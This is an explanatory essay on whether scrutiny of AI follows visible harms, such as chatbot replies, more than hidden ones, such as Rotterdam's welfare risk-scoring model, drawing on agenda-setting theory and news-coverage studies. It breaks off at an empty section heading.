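# Visible and hidden AI harms: how public attention sets the agenda for oversight

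## The claim, its terms and how it could be tested

AI systems cause many kinds of harm, and journalists, regulators and lawmakers can attend to only a few at a time. Political scientists call the short list of problems that hold the attention of the press, the public or lawmakers an agenda. Agenda-setting occurs when attention to a problem in one of these groups, such as the press, raises its importance in another. A common claim is that the agenda for AI follows the harms people can see. On this view, a chatbot's bad reply becomes news within hours, while software that scores people for welfare fraud, policing or hiring can do more damage for years with little notice. The claim matters for how governments should oversee AI, including the most capable models, whose developers do much of their work out of public view.

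Two cases show the contrast. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel firm DPD, couldn't get a useful answer from the company's support chatbot, so he began to play with it. When he asked it to exaggerate its hatred of DPD, it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. It also wrote a haiku saying much the same and swore at him. Beauchamp posted screenshots on X. One post drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. The harm was mostly embarrassment for DPD, which blamed a system update and switched off the part responsible.

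The city of Rotterdam used a model that gave each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score. One recipient, Imane, was put in the "high risk" group because of her background and personal history. External auditors later found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to an account of her case on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. A claimant in her position therefore had no score to photograph. Investigators checked the bank statements of some people who were flagged and visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Small errors could cost people part or all of their benefits.

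### How a reply and a score come about

A chatbot like DPD's runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of human writing. It predicts which words are likely to come next in the conversation, picks one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The user reads the reply at once and usually knows that a machine wrote it. Such a reply is a visible output, meaning something an ordinary person can see, recognise as AI, copy and show to others. AI-generated images are often visible outputs too.

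A decision system scores, ranks or decides about people, often without their knowledge. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described the common type to a group of US senators in *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI* (2023). These tools learn from the records of past patients, borrowers or defendants, then estimate what a new person will do. Most use simple regression, a statistical technique about a century old. Other decision systems apply fixed rules instead of learning from data.

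Rotterdam's model was somewhat more elaborate. Its training data came from people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and the fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The software used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, to build 500 decision trees. A tree is a chain of up to nine questions that ends in a number. The software built each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, then combined their numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and sent those at the top for investigation, on average about 1,000 people a year. Claimants who were investigated did not see the ranking.

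Staff often decide how to act on a person's score, which makes the software's role harder to determine. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, and that the department insists staff will make all the decisions. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit. A month earlier, a minister had told MPs in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation, though a claimant who has to produce her bank statements may not feel the difference.

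The same technology can produce visible outputs or work inside a decision system. An employer can use a language model to rank résumés, for example, and the applicants will see no more of the model than Rotterdam's claimants saw of the 500 decision trees used to score them.

### The parts of visibility

Visibility covers several things that can vary separately. One is whether a person notices the harm at all. A rejected job applicant knows about the rejection but cannot know that a faulty score put a weaker candidate ahead.

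Someone who notices the harm may still not recognise AI as the cause. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that automation helps select Universal Credit claimants for reviews that arrive with minimal explanation. Data & Society's *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* argues that the capacity to resist such harms also depends on a shared ability to describe them. Even people who recognise the cause may be able to do little about it. In AlgorithmWatch's *Fighting in the Dark*, a French welfare caseworker recalls that her only advice to people in trouble with the system was that there was nothing they could do, because it was the algorithm's fault.

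Harms also differ in how easily people can reproduce them. Anyone with access to a chatbot can type in the same request and, allowing for some randomness in the replies, see whether the fault recurs. A claimant, however, cannot rerun the model that scored her. Lighthouse Reports could rerun Rotterdam's model only after the city handed it over. Its reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and compared the scores. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), they had the data only because city officials had accidentally left it in the source code of some charts.

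News of a harm also spreads more easily when the person affected can show it to others. When a Virgin Money chatbot apparently mistook the bank's name for an insult and scolded a customer, the customer posted a self-explanatory screenshot on LinkedIn and the bank apologised (Fortune, 2025). People harmed at the same time as many others can find one another and compare experiences, while a thousand people a year who face investigation one by one may each assume they were just unlucky.

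These parts overlap with a list of filters that determine which harms enter an incident database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms compiled mostly from news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six: someone must be able to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and the harm must fall within its scope. The last two filters concern the catalogue more than the harm. Reproducibility and simultaneous suffering are not on the list, but they affect how quickly a complaint becomes a story.

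The table applies the five parts to four cases. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| | DPD chatbot | Private chat about suicide | Rotterdam risk score | Suspended Universal Credit payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person notices the harm | Yes | Perhaps not | Notices the investigation | Yes, the money stops |
| Recognises AI as the cause | Yes | Knows it is AI, may not blame it | Rarely | Not from the suspension alone |
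| Can reproduce it | Yes, until DPD switched it off | In part | No | No |
| Can show it to others | Yes | Yes, at a cost to privacy | Hardly | Can show the missing payment |
| Suffers it with many others | Little sign of it | Many people, each alone | Many people, each alone | Unclear |

The two middle columns matter most for what follows because they show that a chatbot harm can stay nearly as hidden as a welfare score. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million by December 2025. At that rate, roughly 1.3 million people a week would have such conversations. Many of them may get a helpful answer, but if one gets a dangerous answer, perhaps only the company has a record of it, and the user may have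 strong reasons not to tell anyone.

The last column gives counterexamples. The DWP used to suspend payments automatically to accounts that its software flagged as suspicious, and people notice when their money does not arrive. According to the Big Issue, a senior official told MPs in January 2024 that the department had dropped the practice after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. Harms from decision systems can even become national scandals, as in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the authorities wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud.

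Delay needs its own measure, detection lag, which is the time from the first harm to its public exposure. The time from exposure to remedy is measured separately. In Rotterdam's case, the length of the lag depends heavily on the chosen end point. The city deployed its model in 2017, auditors criticised it and the city paused it in 2021, and the public got a full account only in 2023, six years after deployment by The Markup's count.

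### Impact, and why it is hard to compare

Impact means how many people a harm affects, how badly, for how long, and how reversible it is. Human-rights bodies define it similarly. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a method for assessing the risks of AI systems, uses scale, scope, probability and reversibility. In human-rights practice, scale usually means how grave a harm is, and scope means how many people it reaches. Probability matters for harms that have not happened yet.

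Even with a definition, harms are hard to compare. A family's lost benefits and a teenager's self-harm have no common unit, and any single ranking needs weights on which reasonable people will disagree. The weights make no difference when one harm is worse on every count. In other cases, an honest comparison has to include the weights used.

Choosing a baseline for measuring harm is also difficult. Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms And Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision making and Generative AI* (2025) points out that human decisions are fallible too, so an automated system may be more or less harmful than what it replaced. Rotterdam would presumably have investigated some claimants without any model. The model's contribution is the difference between the people it picked and those whom caseworkers, or a lottery, would have picked, and in what followed for each group. Chatbots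 require the same comparison, because a person in distress might otherwise have found a worse answer on a web forum or called a friend.

Comparisons of harm also depend on exposure, the number of people, decisions or conversations in which a given harm could occur. Suppose a welfare model wrongly flags one in ten of 1,000 people, while a chatbot fails badly with one in 100,000 of its 850 million weekly users. The welfare model is 10,000 times as likely to fail any given person, yet it harms 100 people and the chatbot 8,500. Which is worse depends on whether one compares rates or totals, and writers on both sides of this debate can choose the figure that suits them. The numbers are often missing for decision systems, but DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* is an exception. According to its official record, the model scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit for fraud risk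 before they are paid. The DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, which gives a rough sense of the model's reach.

Some harms are hard to count. Lu (2024) argues in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* that algorithmic harms are often small and invisible individually, so they add up while eluding regulators. The usual definitions of harm make this problem worse for anyone who relies on incident data. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) counts something as AI harm only where a system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. This is a sensible rule for sorting cases, but Hoffmann accepts that it leaves out harms that never take the form of a single incident, such as the effect on education of relying too heavily on AI.

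The most serious problem in testing the claim is circularity. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of reported incidents mixes up how readily people report a harm, how widely the system is used, and how often it does damage per use. Anyone who uses news-based counts to measure impact will find that attention matches impact, because the counts themselves depend on news coverage. A fair test needs an independent measure of impact, such as an audit (a systematic check of a system's data, code, outputs or effects), court records, government statistics or a company's own logs.

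### Three claims in one

The claim that scrutiny follows what can be seen contains three separate claims, and each could fail while the others stood.

If public attention follows visibility, then among AI harms of similar impact, the ones people can notice, attribute and show should get more news coverage and cause more public concern. Hidden harms that regularly got as much coverage as equally serious visible ones would count against this claim. So would a hidden harm that became easy to demonstrate, through a leak or an audit, but drew no more attention than before. Cases where a hidden harm is exposed are especially useful because the harm stays the same while its visibility changes.

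Another part of the claim is that attention to AI harms does not match their impact. This is separate from whether attention follows visibility, because the most visible harms might also be the worst. Grok, an AI chatbot, caused a scandal by making sexualised images of real women and children at users' request, and those images were both easy to see and gravely harmful. The claim would fail if independent measures of impact ranked AI harms in roughly the order in which the press and lawmakers already attend to them. It would be weaker, but not refuted, if the ranking by impact changed with every reasonable choice of weights.

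The claim is that lawmakers and regulators act on particular harms because public attention made those harms prominent. One way to test it is to check whether the coverage came before the action. Rules that officials had drafted before the coverage began would be evidence against the claim, and so would heavy coverage that led to no action. Rotterdam is a small example of oversight that began another way, since the city paused its model after criticism from auditors, two years before the full story reached the public. The DWP's retreat on suspended payments fits the claim only loosely, because the department was responding to complaints from claimants and politicians, which are a form of attention but fall well short of heavy media coverage.

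### Rival explanations

Chatbots might dominate the agenda mainly because they reach far more people than any single decision system, rather than because their harms are more visible. ChatGPT alone grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, compared with 30,000 welfare recipients in Rotterdam. If reach fully explains the difference in attention, attention per person exposed should be about equal for the two kinds of system. The gap in reach is smaller than these figures suggest, because there are many decision systems and nobody has added up the people they score.

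Chatbot harms may also be as large as less visible ones. A reply that encourages a suicidal person can lead to that person's death, which no apology or repayment can undo. If chatbot harms are as large, the press and lawmakers are responding sensibly to the damage, and the claim that public attention doesn't match impact is false.

Novelty may also explain why chatbot harms get more attention than harms from statistical scoring. Statistical scoring is decades old, while ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and new things make news. If novelty rather than visibility is the cause, attention to chatbot harms should fade as people get used to chatbots, even though their replies remain just as easy to photograph.

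The remaining rival explanation, which applies more to laws than to headlines, is that some rules are harder to write than others. A rule that a chatbot must tell users it is not human can be written in one sentence. A rule for hiring or welfare software has to specify which decisions it covers, what counts as an adequate explanation and who checks the results, and Narayanan concedes that meaningful auditing is hard and that good practice is still emerging. Lawmakers who cared equally about both problems might therefore pass more chatbot laws. If so, bills on decision systems should be introduced about as often as the attention to those systems would predict, then stall or be narrowed before a vote. If visibility is the better explanation, many of those bills should never be introduced at all.

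## Theory: how some problems win attention and others do not

Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how problems reach the agenda, mostly by looking at elections, pollution and crime. Almost none of the classic work deals with software, so any predictions about chatbots and welfare scores are inferences from research on other subjects.

### News and the public's priorities

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, then journalism researchers at the University of North Carolina, ran the founding study during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published it as *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill who had not yet decided how to vote, because they expected these voters to be the most open to campaign news. They asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same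 weeks, they sorted the political coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television bulletins that reached the town. They then compared the voters' priorities with the media's across five broad issues, including foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights. For major news stories, the correlation was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That figure comes from one town and one campaign, and it compares the voters as a group with the coverage as a whole, so it doesn't show that the people who read the most about crime worried the most about crime. It also doesn't show whether the coverage or the concern came first. Editors may have been printing what their readers already cared about, or editors and readers may both have been reacting to the candidates' speeches. McCombs and Shaw could test one other explanation, that voters noticed only the news that suited them. If they did, the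 many voters who leaned towards a candidate should have had priorities that matched the news about their own side best. In most comparisons, their priorities were closer to the news as a whole. This counts against selective reading, but editors could still have been following their audience.

Experiments have shown that news coverage can change which problems people consider important. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder (1982) had residents of New Haven watch a week of television news that the researchers had secretly edited. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in US defences came to rate defence as a more important problem. Because the researchers decided who saw what, the viewers' worries cannot have caused the coverage. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field then widened from which issues people think about to which features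 of an issue they notice. This matters here because "AI" can rise on the public agenda while most people picture a talking machine and pay no more attention to software that ranks welfare claimants.

News coverage does not always track the underlying problem. G. Ray Funkhouser (1973) compared US news magazines from the 1960s with opinion polls and official statistics. Public concern followed the coverage quite closely, but coverage of the Vietnam war, campus unrest and urban riots peaked a year or more before the events did. Harold Zucker (1978) added that news should have the most influence on issues people cannot experience for themselves. People can learn about prices by shopping and about chatbots by using them, but most will hear of a welfare risk score only if a journalist writes about it. Thin coverage should therefore reduce public attention to decision systems more than to chatbots.

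### Competition and fading

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treat attention as a scarce resource in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). They picture society as a set of public arenas, such as newspapers, courts, legislatures and charities, each with a "carrying capacity" that limits how many problems it can hold at once. Journalists have limited space, for example, and legislators have limited time for hearings. Problems compete for places, and drama, novelty and a good fit with the arena's routines help them get in. People who work in one arena watch the others, so a problem that succeeds in one can spread to others. Problems need fresh drama to keep their places. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in Hudson's *Celebrity status*, describe the resulting hierarchy: a few problems become celebrities, professionals and activists keep a larger number going, and most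 stay at the margins.

A chatbot that swears at a customer competes well for attention, at least the first time. The hundredth rude chatbot is no longer news, so the theory also implies that each new story will have to be stranger or more serious than the last. Decision systems should get little newspaper coverage but do better in arenas that choose their cases differently. A court must deal with a properly brought claim, however dull, and an audit office can work through a schedule. Rotterdam fits this pattern, since auditors examined the system there before the press did.

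The theory is less clear on whether chatbots take attention away from decision systems, and only data on coverage can settle the question. If editors treat the two as separate problems, a chatbot scandal takes space that a story about a welfare decision system might have had. If they treat "AI" as one problem, the scandal may lead them to cover the welfare story too.

The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in how attention ends. His "issue-attention cycle", set out in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), starts with a problem that experts know about and the public ignores. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are confident that the problem can be solved quickly. Next they discover what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines as people grow discouraged or bored. After that, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, but the agencies set up during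 the period of enthusiasm carry on working.

Downs thought the cycle applied best to problems with three features: most people do not suffer from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves. Welfare scoring fits this description almost exactly. Claimants are a minority, taxpayers are told that the software saves money, and regression models are dull. Public interest should therefore fade fast, even after a scandal. Chatbots fit less well because hundreds of millions of people use them and they keep doing new things. If Downs was right, the attention chatbots get for their novelty may fade more slowly than it would for an ordinary gadget.

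Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern by coding 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the height of public concern. In the five areas they cite, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The rise is not universal, since activity in housing, which they leave out of that comparison, peaked in the 1940s and then returned to about its 1930s level. Reorganisation is also a rough measure of policy, as Peters and Hogwood accept, because officials can reorganise an agency and go on doing the same work.

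Their finding still means that a burst of attention can have lasting effects. If a scandal leads to a new office with staff and a budget, government can keep working on the problem after the public has moved on. Chatbot harms that reach the peak of public attention may get such offices, while decision systems that never reach it would not.

### From attention to law

Public attention alone does not produce law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy to describe three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, statistics, crises and complaints persuade officials that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone has asked for them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure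 from organised groups. Now and then a "window" opens for a short time, and someone who has been waiting with a proposal attaches it to the problem of the moment.

A shocking chatbot reply can open a policy window, and a short disclosure rule is easy to prepare in advance. Decision systems rarely produce a crisis that officials recognise as one, so attention to their harms depends on statistics, and a welfare agency is more likely to count the fraud it finds than the people it wrongly suspects. Kingdon's scheme also helps to separate two explanations for a lack of rules on decision systems. If the rules are hard to write, the problem is in the policy stream, and we should find lawmakers who want to act but have no workable draft. If the harm is hidden, workable drafts should exist but go unused.

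Kingdon concluded that news coverage mostly magnified movements that had begun elsewhere. His interviewees described the media as important in about a quarter of the interviews, compared with more than four in five for interest groups. This is some evidence against the claim that coverage drives lawmakers to act on particular harms. However, insiders may not notice how much the news shapes what they regard as urgent, and his fieldwork ended decades before social media.

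Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed issues over much longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that policy on most issues barely changes for years and then shifts abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium, after a theory of evolution. In their explanation, a small group of agencies, companies and legislators initially controls an issue and shares a favourable image of it. Outsiders have little reason to interfere with something that sounds technical and beneficial. Civilian nuclear power was in this position in the 1950s, when people associated it with progress and cheap energy. Opponents then drew attention to its dangers, which gave courts, state regulators and other congressional committees a reason to get involved. Their involvement led to more criticism, which drew in more participants, and the original group lost control.

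Welfare fraud detection has a similar protective image, since few people will object to catching cheats. Under Baumgartner and Jones's account, such software would run for years with small adjustments, until a leak or court case led people to see it as persecution rather than efficiency and the response came all at once. The account therefore predicts a long detection lag and then a scandal larger than any single chatbot reply would cause, rather than permanent neglect. The Dutch childcare benefits affair seems to fit that prediction better than it fits permanent neglect. But famous scandals involve only the systems whose image did change, so they can't show how many others remain neglected.

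### Scares and slow harms

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain how public alarm can feed itself. They start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Suppose a striking event makes a few people say that a danger is serious. Others who know little about it take their concern as evidence and repeat it, while some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Each repetition puts more examples into circulation and removes some of the dissent, which makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable to the next person. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. It requires people to react to one another, not just to the same event. They call people who try to start a cascade availability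 entrepreneurs.

The main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. By 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company had put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an old canal there, covered it with earth and sold the land to the local school board for a dollar. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed. Newspapers reported residents' fears about burnt children and black sludge. Tests found carcinogens in basements, at low levels that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged to be no threat. In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, learned of the stories. She went from door to door, organised protests and told residents to report every health complaint, however small. Neighbours who had been feuding began to compare air readings.

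That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and very young children to leave temporarily. The families left behind wanted to know why their health counted for less. The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed within weeks to move 239 families. In 1980 someone leaked a study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents before the EPA's reviewers had seen it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Residents took two EPA officials hostage. The next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and by the end of the year Congress had passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. By then, reviewers had discredited the chromosome study, and the EPA had tested 6,000 samples from the evacuated area and elsewhere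 without finding evidence of contamination.

Kuran and Sunstein note that the EPA had been drafting a law on waste sites before the 1978 headlines. They credit the publicity with getting the bill through Congress, but officials had already noticed the problem. Testing only whether coverage came before the vote would miss this.

Critics reply that the cases understate real hazards. Austin and colleagues (2011) followed up former Love Canal residents and found more premature births than expected and more malformations among some of the boys, though the numbers were small and the estimates uncertain. The same complaint applies to Kuran and Sunstein's other long example, the apple chemical Alar. A campaign group put the risk at one cancer for every 4,200 exposed preschool children, and the EPA later put it at one in 250,000. Across 20 million children, the lower figure still means 80 cancers.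 Two defenders of the campaign, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, maintained that its science was solid, while a United Nations panel found no danger to people. Kuran and Sunstein answer that their argument doesn't depend on the examples. That is fair for the mechanism, since people can imitate one another about real dangers too. But the examples matter a great deal to their case for protecting regulators from public pressure, because that case depends on how often cascades are wrong.

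A chatbot failure can easily start a cascade because a single screenshot gives people a vivid example that is easy to share. Unlike Love Canal residents, who couldn't test their own chromosomes, people who see a bad reply can often try the same prompt, so the cascade produces some evidence as well as alarm. With a decision system, there is usually no first example to start a cascade. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) notes that people who ignore probability may also treat a real risk as if it didn't exist, which would be the more likely error with decision systems.

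In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon uses "slow violence" for damage that happens gradually and out of sight, spread over so much time and space that people seldom think of it as violence. His examples include climate change, deforestation and the poisons left behind by wars. A toxin that shortens lives over thirty years doesn't give an editor a picture and a date, as an explosion does, and the people it harms are often poor and have few ways to make themselves heard. Nixon was mainly interested in writers who found stories and images for such harms. He interprets cases and does not try to measure how much coverage they received.

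The waste at Love Canal may have been harming people slowly for more than twenty years before Gibbs and her neighbours carried a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol, an event that news crews could film. The waste had not changed, so the episode supports the view that visibility affects attention, regardless of how dangerous the waste was.

Nixon's idea only partly fits decision systems. Losing a month's benefits is sudden and obvious to the person it happens to, but the pattern is dispersed across thousands of households that have no contact with one another. Some effects of chatbots may fit the idea better, even though chatbot outputs are visible. Growing dependence on a machine for company or schoolwork, for example, builds up over many pleasant conversations that give nobody a reason to take a screenshot.

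### Fire alarms and police patrols

The theories so far concern how a problem gets noticed. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked how legislators choose to look for problems. They argued that the US Congress did supervise government agencies, by a method that many scholars had overlooked when they complained that it neglected this duty.

McCubbins and Schwartz compared two methods of legislative oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violations and seek remedies (quoted in Johnson 2003, *Governing in the Absence of Angels*). Legislators then wait for complaints rather than searching for violations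 themselves.

McCubbins and Schwartz assume that legislators want credit from potential supporters. A legislator on patrol spends hours on agency decisions that bother nobody, and even when she finds a fault she may earn no thanks, because the voters concerned hadn't complained. She can inspect only a sample, so she will miss many violations that do upset her supporters. An alarm brings her a complaint from someone who will be grateful for her help. Others do most of the work, since the complainants gather the evidence and the courts and agencies handle many of the disputes. Alarms also help with vague laws. If Congress has told an agency to act "reasonably", a patrol has no clear standard to inspect against, but complaints show what people find unreasonable. McCubbins and Schwartz conclude that a sensible legislator will rely mainly on alarms, and that the public may get better oversight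 as a result. They concede that alarms favour the interests of particular people and groups over those of the public at large, and say that whether this is a fault depends on one's politics.

Legislators don't always rely on alarms. Johnson reports that the political scientist Joel Aberbach found patrols more common than alarms in later Congresses, at least in domestic policy. Aberbach argued that voters had lost faith in government and wanted existing programmes fixed, so legislators now earned credit for patrolling. His explanation supports McCubbins and Schwartz's view that legislators choose the oversight that earns them credit, but undercuts their conclusion that legislators prefer alarms.

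A greater difficulty is that an alarm works only if the victim notices the harm, connects it with the agency and suspects that the agency broke a rule. Someone then has to believe her. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that people who raise alarms have interests of their own, so their reports are not automatically credible. Discussing a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins, she says a report can be credible if making it requires some sacrifice, if lying is penalised, or if the complainant is known to want what the legislator wants. In the model, organised groups already understand an agency's proposals, but unorganised ones must spend effort to learn about them, and a claimant with a risk score is almost completely unorganised.

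As a hypothetical example, suppose a welfare model wrongly flags 1,000 people. One in ten suspects that software was responsible, one in ten of those complains, and one in ten of the complaints includes evidence an outsider can check. Legislators hear one convincing complaint. Suppose also that a chatbot gives 1,000 equally harmful replies. Nine in ten users know where the reply came from, one in ten of those complains, and nine in ten of the complaints include a screenshot. Legislators hear 81 convincing complaints. The harm and the willingness to complain are the same in both cases, yet anyone who judged by the complaints would think the chatbot 81 times worse. The gap would close or reverse if the chatbot's harmful replies came in private conversations about suicide.

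The alarm system is even weaker below the national level. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones and that watchdog groups and a shrinking press follow them less closely. State or local bodies make many of the decisions that matter here, such as those on benefits and policing.

The history of US intelligence shows that abuses can escape attention when the victims don't know about them. For decades after 1947, by Johnson's account, Congress supervised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lightly, and some members preferred not to be told what it was doing. People whose letters the government secretly opened did not complain because they did not know. The *New York Times* raised the alarm in late 1974 with articles alleging that the CIA was spying inside the United States. Investigators then found illegal mail opening and wiretaps, along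 with intelligence files on more than a million Americans. Only after this alarm did the Senate and the House each set up a permanent committee to watch the agencies, which is a form of patrol. Patrolling was also harder than in other fields. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence, told Good Authority that Congress can usually get information from think tanks and interest groups, but that secrecy leaves it on its own.

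Legislators can make alarms work better because they decide how people can raise them. A duty to tell people that software scored them, and how to challenge the result, would let more victims take the first step toward a complaint. Britain's suspended benefit payments show that an alarm can work without such a notice when the harm is obvious enough. Notice helps a rejected job applicant less, because finding the error would require comparing her with the other applicants, which only a patrol can do.

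### Bias or responsiveness

Scholars disagree most sharply over whether lawmakers make a mistake when they follow public attention. Kuran and Sunstein think lawmakers often do. They want civil servants to be better insulated from sudden public demands, and they want peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of scientific evidence about risks. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, defended the public in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He argued that experts tend to rank dangers by expected deaths, while ordinary people also care, reasonably, about dread, whether those at risk chose it and who gets the benefits. On this view, someone who worries more about a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm than about a larger number of wrongly delayed payments may understand both harms well.

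The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kuran and Sunstein say that setting priorities is more than a technical exercise and should reflect people's considered values. They object to priorities based on false beliefs, so what matters is whether people would keep their priorities if they knew the facts. That question can at least be answered for chatbots, because people have seen the harm and formed a view of it. People often have no view about decision systems. The public has not compared welfare scoring with chatbots and decided that welfare scoring matters less, so treating its silence as a preference would not be very democratic.

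It doesn't follow that officials should set the priorities instead. Kuran and Sunstein had in mind regulators judging risks that companies create, but in welfare and policing the government runs the software. Rotterdam's officials were fairly well insulated from public pressure, and they used their model for about four years. A cost-benefit analysis by the same officials would probably have included the money recovered from fraud and might have missed people's fear of a home visit. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), which tested whether public attention to AI leads that of Congress, suggests that people with first-hand experience of faulty government systems could act as "citizen experts". These people would first have to know that a system was involved.

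## News coverage: which AI harms are reported, and whether policymakers follow

If more visible harms get more attention, news about AI should cover chatbot replies and generated images much more than software that scores people. Several research teams have sorted large numbers of articles by the harms they describe, but their categories rarely separate these two kinds of system, which makes the prediction hard to check.

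### What the news covered from 2022 to 2024

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the largest of these counts in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Their 41 keywords included "chatbot", "deepfake" and "predictive policing", and the search returned about 1.2 million links. They kept only links to national outlets whose political leaning a rating site had assessed, then tried to download the articles. Paywalls and dead links blocked about three-quarters of the downloads. That left 42,853 articles from 27 countries, 43% of them from the United States.

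GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, picked out articles that described an effect of AI and wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand to settle the categories, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. It did poorly on some categories, so the researchers analysed only the six in which it found at least 70% of the examples they had found by hand. One article can fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

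| Category | What it contains | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs and other economic harm, deception, political manipulation, authoritarian uses, defamation, damage to journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination and bias, copyright and other rights, crime | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Mental and emotional health, over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity and human contact | 14.2% |
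| Content safety | Child abuse material, hate, sexual images made without consent, violence and extremism | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction or the collapse of civilisation | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, carbon emissions, mining | 1.9% |

Economic harm alone appears in about a quarter of the articles, more than content safety and cognitive harm combined. This fits poorly with the view that shocking outputs dominate the news, because content safety includes some of the most widely shared AI scandals, such as the fake nude images of Taylor Swift and the chatbot that encouraged a man to kill the Queen. Allaham and colleagues were surprised that such severe harms got so little coverage. But a deepfake of a politician is also a visible output, and it would probably be classed as a societal risk, so the table can't be used to calculate the total share for visible outputs.

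The shares also combine feared harms with harms that have already happened. The researchers told GPT-4o to include harms that "may" happen, so a columnist's forecast of mass unemployment counts the same as a report of a person who has already lost her benefits. GPT-4o also recognised only about five of the 97 summaries in the hand-sorted sample that the researchers found to contain no real harm.

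Decision systems are even harder to find in the results. The researchers put automated decision-making, such as social scoring and profiling, under "operational misuse", together with unsafe self-driving vehicles and unreliable legal or medical advice. Operational misuse belonged to a broader group, system and operational risks, which the researchers left out of the analysis because the model found only 49% of their examples in it. By the model's rough count, this group held 14% of all the summaries, twice as many as cognitive harm. Other harms from decision systems fell under discrimination, which would include both a biased hiring tool and an image generator that sexualises women. Because "algorithm" was not a keyword, a report on a "welfare algorithm" that never used a term such as "AI" or "machine learning" would not have entered the sample.

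### Same category, different harms

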